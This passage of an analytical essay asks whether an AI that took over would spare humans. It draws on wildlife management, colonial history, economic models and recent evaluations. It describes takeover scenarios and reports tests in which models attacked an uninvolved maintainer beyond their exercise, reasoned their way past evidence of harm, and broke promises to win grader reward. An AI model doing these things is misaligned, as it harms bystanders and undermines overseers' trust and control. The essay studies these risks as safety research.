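In a 2026 online response to Greenblatt, Levin says he thinks Greenblatt gives too much probability to outcomes in which a takeover kills a large part of humanity and spares the rest. People would try to stop an AI that was boiling the oceans, he argues, and either they would succeed early or the AI would have to destroy them as a threat.

Levin adds that human defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until patients overwhelm them, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. Similarly, most air accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies each choice would lose it, since current systems often seem confused or malicious when they defy people.

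Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in zoo-like conditions, and only an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent.

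The objection is most convincing against Greenblatt's scenarios in which expansion kills billions of people but not everyone. It is less convincing against scenarios in which most people survive, because an AI might disarm people without killing them. Greenblatt notes that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, partly because mass killing provokes resistance. Critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

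The AI's strength would matter a lot. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents might kill billions of people to make sure of winning, while a far stronger one would have less to fear from leaving them alive. The AI would have to take over before it could expand, so one with only a slight advantage could kill most humans before it reached the point where sparing them would take little sacrifice, even if it cared slightly about them.

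### Trading with ants

An AI that gave humans no weight might still spare them if they were useful. The usual objection is that people do not trade with ants, but Katja Grace (2023), founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks it is based on a misunderstanding of ants.

Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, mending cracks and chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a colony of a million eats about 3 dollars' worth of sugar a day, and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for 5 dollars. People don't hire ants, because they can't tell them what to do or promise them anything in return. Communicating even a simple offer, such as honey if the ants left the house, would benefit both sides.

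Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not arise. But ants can do things humans cannot, and Grace accepts that there may eventually be nothing humans do better than AI. The comparison therefore gives some hope for a period when AI is powerful but people still have useful skills, and less for the time after that.

### Thompson's model of a selfish AI

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence with no concern for humans might still have reasons not to take everything they own. In his model, the AI wants zinc, which humans produce. If governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. The harder cases are those where the AI is too strong to punish.

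Suppose that several AIs each control a territory and people can move between them. An AI that seizes everything will drive its producers to a rival. If a single AI controls the whole world, people cannot leave, but they will produce less if they expect to lose it all. The same condition covers both cases. S is what the AI gets by seizing everything once, and s is what it gets in each later period, when people have fled or cut production. T is what it gets in every period if it takes only part of their output. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit received a period from now. The AI takes only part if

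T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With invented values of 100 for S, 30 for T and 10 for s, δ must be at least 0.78. An AI that expected to exist for thousands of years could easily be that patient. It would treat people as a source of taxes and might even invest in their productivity, though Thompson accepts that its rule could amount to slavery.

Thompson warns against building short-sighted AIs because, in his model, a short-sighted AI that is already powerful steals more than a far-sighted one. Some safety researchers favour short-sighted AIs because they might be less inclined to seek power.

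He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on, so there is no extra zinc for the AI to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than whatever it could gain by ignoring humans.

### Would human output stay worth having?

All of Thompson's harder cases assume that an AI would want what humans produce. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country can gain from trade even with one that is worse at producing everything. The AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, but its time might be better spent designing spacecraft.

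Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

But this calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive. They need food, land and energy, which Freedonia might use more productively itself. American farmers faced that choice with horses, and most replaced them once tractors were cheaper. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans were better than a superintelligence at turning sunlight into what it wanted.

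Thompson's model leaves out this option, but it is easy to add. Suppose that the AI can remove people at a one-off cost of K and use their land and energy to earn M in every period. Removing them is better than taxing them if

(M − T)/(1 − δ) > K

If T stays at 30, M is 35 and K is 50, an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 goes on taxing people, but one with a discount factor of 0.95 removes them. The more patient AI is more willing to accept the loss from removing people now for a small gain in every later period. Patience therefore endangers humans here, whereas in Thompson's version it protects them by making their future output more valuable to the AI.

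Other economic models suggest that M could eventually exceed T. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that people can remain cost-effective alongside superintelligence if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing power. But the wages must also match what people could get elsewhere. After a takeover, workers may have no alternative, but they would still need enough to live on, and as computing got cheaper, the wage at which they were worth employing could fall below that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that humans will keep a comparative advantage only in two shrinking areas: some kinds of physical work, and work whose results are hard to measure. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy with AIs of differing power, in which much more powerful AIs bring no economic benefit to weaker AIs or to humans.

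None of these models shows when human work would lose its value. Thompson's argument may hold for some years after a takeover, particularly if robots are scarce and the AI needs people to run mines and power stations. That would give the AI a reason to delay killing them but not to spare them permanently.

People with nothing to sell could still offer not to resist. Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that an AI would usually prefer a settlement to a war because both sides lose something by fighting. However, a selfish AI would never give up more for peace than it expected to lose in a war. It would expect to lose less as it grew stronger, so it might later gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, unless people kept some lasting way to punish it.

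## Where the comparison between animals and humans holds and where it fails

Unlike wolves, people could try to reach a settlement with a powerful AI. But they could also build a second AI to overthrow the first, which would make people more dangerous to it than wolves were to ranchers. The table lists six factors that decided what happened to wild animals and how each would probably affect humans after an AI takeover.

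| Factor | Effect on wild animals | Probable effect on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sparing | Scarce land made large animals expensive to keep | Against them while the AI is confined to Earth, strongly in their favour once it can expand into space |
| Threat | Attacks on people and livestock led to culls | Strongly against their freedom, less strongly against their survival |
| Usefulness | Protected animals until a substitute became cheaper | In their favour at first, then fading |
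| Weight | Small and uneven, but enough to save many species | Probably in their favour, but very uncertain |
| Competition among the powerful | Hunters with no claim to the herds destroyed the bison | Strongly against them if several AIs compete, none if one AI rules alone |
| Law | Protected animals while voters and courts supported it | Weakly in their favour at best |

### Land, danger and work

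Wild animals need land that people could farm, and land has stayed scarce even as people have grown richer. An AI that could expand into space would escape this limit, and sparing humans would then take only a tiny share of its resources, as Christiano argues. But it would start on Earth, where people occupy most of the good land and use most of the electricity. If it wanted to build quickly, leaving all of that to humans could mean giving up most of the resources within its reach. The pressure on humans would therefore be greatest in the first years, and they would have to survive those years to benefit from the AI's later wealth.

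Humans could build a rival to a powerful AI, whereas even animals that can kill people pose no such threat to wildlife managers. An AI would have a strong reason to take this ability away from people, though it would not have to kill them to do so. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An AI that controlled the factories could stop people from building a powerful rival, much as a vet can castrate a hippo instead of shooting it. It would still have to look for hidden computers. On Santiago Island, managers spent nearly half a million dollars confirming that they had killed every goat. Computers could be harder to find because people would hide them deliberately, so an AI that spared people would probably watch them closely.

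During a takeover, people's ability to harm an AI could also protect them. An AI that still depended on power stations run by people would risk losing its electricity if it attacked them.

Humans would be worth keeping for their labour for a while. Unlike farm horses, they can learn new work and suggest it themselves, which might delay their replacement by machines. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes that a superintelligence might also keep other species as insurance, in case they have abilities or experiences that it cannot reproduce. This would be a reason to keep some humans, but a small remaining population might be enough.

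### Rivals and courts

Like the bison hunters, rival AIs would have little reason to hold back unless the others did too, but they might find it easier to reach an agreement. AIs that had taken over the world could probably stop anyone from building more AIs, whereas new hunters could always join the bison hunt. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's programs for plans to cheat, although no one knows whether this would work. A single AI would not need an agreement, because it would have no rivals.

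Rivalry between powerful agents can also protect weaker creatures. Sioux resistance kept hide hunters out of most of the northern range for several years, and the bison there outlasted the southern herd. An AI that defended a territory for its own reasons might also protect the people living in it.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry less about sharing values with machines and more about sharing a legal system with them. He reasons that if AIs relied on property law to keep the peace among themselves, they would hesitate to rob humans, because doing so would weaken a system they all needed. This is the best argument that law would help people after a takeover. The wildlife record counts against it, because Congress withdrew protection from the snail darter's river and from the wolves of the Rockies without making anyone's house or savings less secure.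 AIs could likewise remove humans' legal protections while keeping their own.

### What speech would change

People did much of their harm to animals out of ignorance. Indian farmers poisoned vultures for about ten years before anyone worked out why the birds were dying. Sri Lankan officials moved elephants to parks, but the elephants left. Unlike animals, humans could tell an AI what was hurting them and which of two plans they preferred, so an AI that cared about them a little would not have to guess.

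But knowing that the drug was harmful did not always save the vultures, because some farmers kept using it after the ban. Similarly, being able to speak helps the weaker party only if the stronger one is willing to act on what it hears.

### Weaker human peoples

Stronger nations have often taken land from people who could speak, bargain and sue. Human history might therefore provide some of the best evidence about how an AI would treat humans. The comparison is about how the powerful behaved and does not imply that their victims were like animals.

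In the 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own language. Georgia wanted their land, where prospectors had found gold, and in 1830 Congress passed a law to move Native peoples west of the Mississippi. The Cherokee fought in the courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make Georgia comply. A small group of Cherokee then signed a treaty giving up the land, without authority from their government. The Cherokee government sent Congress a petition against it with more than 15,000 names, but the treaty won the required two-thirds of the Senate by a single vote. Soldiers began rounding people up in 1838. Of about 16,000 Cherokee who went west, perhaps 4,000 died.

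In Tasmania, more than fifty years before the bounty on thylacines, the colonial government offered 5 pounds for each Aboriginal adult captured alive and 2 pounds for each child. Officials then persuaded or forced about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, supposedly for their own protection. Most died there, many from disease, and only 47 remained when the government moved them back in 1847. This resembles the relocation of animals more than eradication, since the officials wanted the people gone from the farmland and cared too little about whether they survived elsewhere.

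In several ways, these cases are closer than wildlife management to what humans would face from an AI. The weaker side understood what was happening, made treaties and had friends among the powerful. The stronger side mainly wanted land and shared many of its victims' values, so it was partially aligned with them. People have also made larger sacrifices for other people than any they have made for animals. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. That is around nine times the share of world output that people spend on nature, by the broadest count.

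But this sacrifice is also a reason to doubt the comparison. British abolitionists asked their readers to see an enslaved African as "a man and a brother", and no one could make that appeal to an AI, because it would not be a fellow human. Conquerors could also use the people they conquered as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and converts, and the gap in ability between them was small. Europeans had an advantage in guns and ships, but others could copy these within a generation or two. Humans might never catch up with a superintelligence.

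The history of weaker peoples is probably the better guide to the early period, when an AI still needs human workers and has to worry about resistance. Wildlife is the better guide to what might follow, when people would have little to offer or withhold. Even for the early period, the Cherokee case weakens the hope that speech and courts would protect people, because the Cherokee won their case and still lost their land. They did survive as a people, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

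### One powerful species, changing slowly

People have made thousands of separate decisions about wolves, bison and owls, but a single species made all of them. Christiano's argument uses humans as the only known example of a highly intelligent mind. One example can change a person's estimate only so much, and a simple formula shows how far. Suppose that somebody's starting opinion is as strong as if they had already seen a powerful species that cared slightly about weaker creatures and b that did not. After they learn about humans, who do care slightly, their estimate for the next powerful mind becomes

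(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

Someone with no strong view, for whom a and b are both 1, moves from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. A sceptic for whom a is 1 and b is 9 moves from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. The example raises both estimates but does not bring them closer together. The formula also assumes that humans and AIs are random draws from the same pool, which is doubtful because people's concern for animals may have grown out of instincts for raising children and living in groups, and AIs have no such evolutionary history.

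Human concern for animals developed slowly. More than three centuries passed between the first colonial bounties on wolves and federal protection. That protection still helped wolves because many had survived in Canada and Alaska. Tasmania protected the thylacine 59 days before the last known one died. An AI might remake the Earth within a few years of taking over, and humans would have no refuge as wolves did in Canada and Alaska.

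Although an AI would think much faster than people, its attitudes might not change any faster, because the change in American attitudes toward wolves seems to have had more to do with city life, and perhaps films, than with thinking harder about wolves. An AI might also prevent its own goals from changing, because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Wolf hunters could not stop their grandchildren from seeing wolves differently. An AI that could fix its goals in this way would be more dangerous if it were indifferent to people and more reliable if it were kind.

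### Do unequal creatures mostly leave each other alone?

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, draws a much more hopeful conclusion from nature. He argues that a powerful AI with goals unlike people's would most probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because most pairs of species deal with each other that way. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees because they need pollinators, swim away from jellyfish because that takes less effort than exterminating them, and ignore most plankton.

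Brennan-Marquez expects this pattern to continue however capable AI becomes. Greater ability makes killing easier, but also avoidance and cooperation, so he sees no reason for the balance to shift towards killing. It might even shift the other way, since the main obstacle to cooperation between species has been that they cannot talk. He also points out that destroying an opponent gets harder as the survivors become desperate.

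Brennan-Marquez's count of peaceful relationships is too optimistic a guide to what humans should expect. Most species are small or live in places that people do not want. Humans live on the land and use the energy that an AI would probably want first, so they are more like lions, which have lost 94 per cent of their historical range, than like plankton. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species, and that the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. This concession weakens his argument more than it first appears to, because most known extinctions were side effects of people pursuing other goals. He also counts the domestication of humans as an acceptable outcome and suggests that people might flourish under it, though many people would call it a catastrophe.

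The wildlife record gives his claim about ability mixed support. For rats on islands, greater ability meant more killing, because better poisons and aerial baiting let managers attempt more eradications. For wolves, greater wealth has made it easier to pay for guard dogs, electric fences and compensation for dead sheep. Under the rule for comparing options, the outcome depends on which option becomes cheaper faster, and nothing guarantees that their costs will fall at the same rate. The rising cost of removing the last animals did not stop the hunters on Santiago from killing the final thousand goats.

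### Learning how people justify their treatment of animals

AIs learn largely from human writing, which is full of kindness but also contains people's reasons for ranking themselves above animals. According to an argument that appeared online in 2026, this ranking could be fatal to humans. People usually justify the ranking by traits such as intelligence, rich experience and the ability to create art. An AI might learn the general rule that beings with more of these traits count for more. It could then imagine, build or meet beings as far above humans as humans are above squirrels, and under that rule it would put those beings' interests first.

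An AI that ranked some beings above humans could harm people without hating them, just as planners build dams without adding up the losses of the squirrels in the valley. Ordinary tests would not expose this ranking. The AI would give sensible answers about whether to save a child before a dog or how much to spend on a hospital, because those questions involve no one it ranks above humans.

One possible answer is that all beings above a certain level count equally, so nobody can outrank a human. But an AI that accepted this might devote everything to making as many beings as possible just above that level. Human writing offers a better defence. Most people reject killing someone to make room for a cleverer replacement, and they do not think a brilliant person has a greater right to live than an ordinary one. An AI that learned from people would come across these views at least as often as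 arguments about animals. But these views mainly forbid killing, so an AI could respect them and still give most of the Earth's resources to its preferred successors, as people leave animals alive but take their land.

Van Belle lists principles that a superintelligence might adopt, and one of them poses the same danger because it gives beings with less developed awareness fewer rights and resources. A more hopeful one is that an AI would treat humans as it hoped its own more powerful successors would treat it. Van Belle is highly confident in both, but admits that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles. The hope that a higher being would treat humans the same way has played little part in the disputes over wolves, owls and hippos. Van Belle has low confidence that an AI would feel it owed humans anything for creating it.

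### How a present system treated a bystander

Researchers can already test some of these ideas on existing AIs, although none holds power over people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 through exercises on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

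The model had described its target as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case in a simulation to find out whether an honest mistake explained the attack. They stopped the model just before it acted and added to its summary of its own work up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 pieces the model continued in every run. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

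The model had the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, once about four of the additions were in place. Some Americans show a comparable gap between judgement and behaviour when they tell a survey that animals should have rights similar to those of humans but still eat meat.

The model also gave poor reasons for believing that the target was not real. Most often it cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that rewarding finished tasks in training encourages it. Tasmania's farmers may have reasoned similarly when they blamed thylacines for sheep that dogs and thieves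 had taken.

In these experiments, an explicit ban protected the target far better than the facts about who would get hurt. This is discouraging because nobody could impose a ban after an AI takeover. But the experiments do not prove that the model would knowingly harm someone, because it may still have believed that everything around it was simulated, whatever the summary stated.

Other models behaved better on the whole. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, though GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that the results were fake. Six other models tried in 8 per cent of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack, mostly cited practical obstacles. Its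 restraint is no more reassuring than that of a bison hunter who stops because too few bison are left.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models' values have improved. More encouragingly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four leading models it tested.

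### What AIs learn from rewards

Wild animals had no say in what humans came to care about, whereas people choose much of what an AI learns from and reward it for helping them. This difference is the best reason to expect an AI to give humans more weight than humans give wildlife. But an AI rewarded for helping people might come to care about whatever earns the rewards instead of the people.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these two apart. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that its grader, the automated system that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse. Both copies then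 had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

The copies of an early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. Copies of a late version broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, so their honesty depended much more on what they expected the grader to reward. An AI like this might treat people well throughout its training and have no reason to continue after a takeover, when no grader could reward or penalise it.

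OpenAI's released models do get safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably remove the tendency. A model that correctly guesses what its grader wants gets the same scores as one that cares about people, so developers can't use the scores to tell them apart.

Training could also produce kindness by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Its main term is

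Change in average trait = covariance of trait and success / average success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are considerate, and that these score 1.1 on average while the others score 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the average score is 1, so one round of selection would raise the considerate share from 50 to 55 per cent, even if the grader did not look for consideration. If considerate answers scored lower than the others, their share would fall. In a simple simulation, traits that correlated positively with reward spread, and those that correlated negatively declined. A trait that no answer showed could not spread. Whether training makes AIs kinder would therefore depend partly on whether kindness helps with the tasks that developers set.

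### Teaching a model to care about animals

Developers could also try to teach concern for weaker creatures directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 invented documents that linked concern for animals with good results. They tested it with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and research. Another AI graded the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and were cautious about unfamiliar creatures that might feel pain. The model scored 77 per cent. A version trained on sample questions and compassionate answers scored 40 per cent, though it was trained on only about a twenty-seventh as much relevant text.

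The effect extended to humans, even though the documents never mentioned them. On a separate test of 15 questions, mostly about compassion for people, a model trained on the animal documents scored significantly higher than one trained on documents about urban density. The advantage remained after further training on unrelated material. This is mild evidence that concern for one kind of creature can extend to another, which would be good for humans if it also held for far more capable AIs.

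The advantage in concern for animals was less durable. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model that had read the documents scored 52.2 per cent and the one that had learned from sample answers scored 51.7, essentially the same. Companies put their models through much more training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested only one small model, and they have not yet checked whether human experts agree with the AI's grades.

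The tests do not measure how much weight the model gives to animals' welfare, because the model never had to give anything up for it. The documents presented kindness to animals as a route to greater efficiency and innovation, so a model could have learned that kindness helps it achieve other goals. To measure the weight, researchers would have to make the model choose between options where sparing the animals meant giving up more and more of another goal, much as New Zealanders were asked to choose between cheaper and less painful ways of killing predators.
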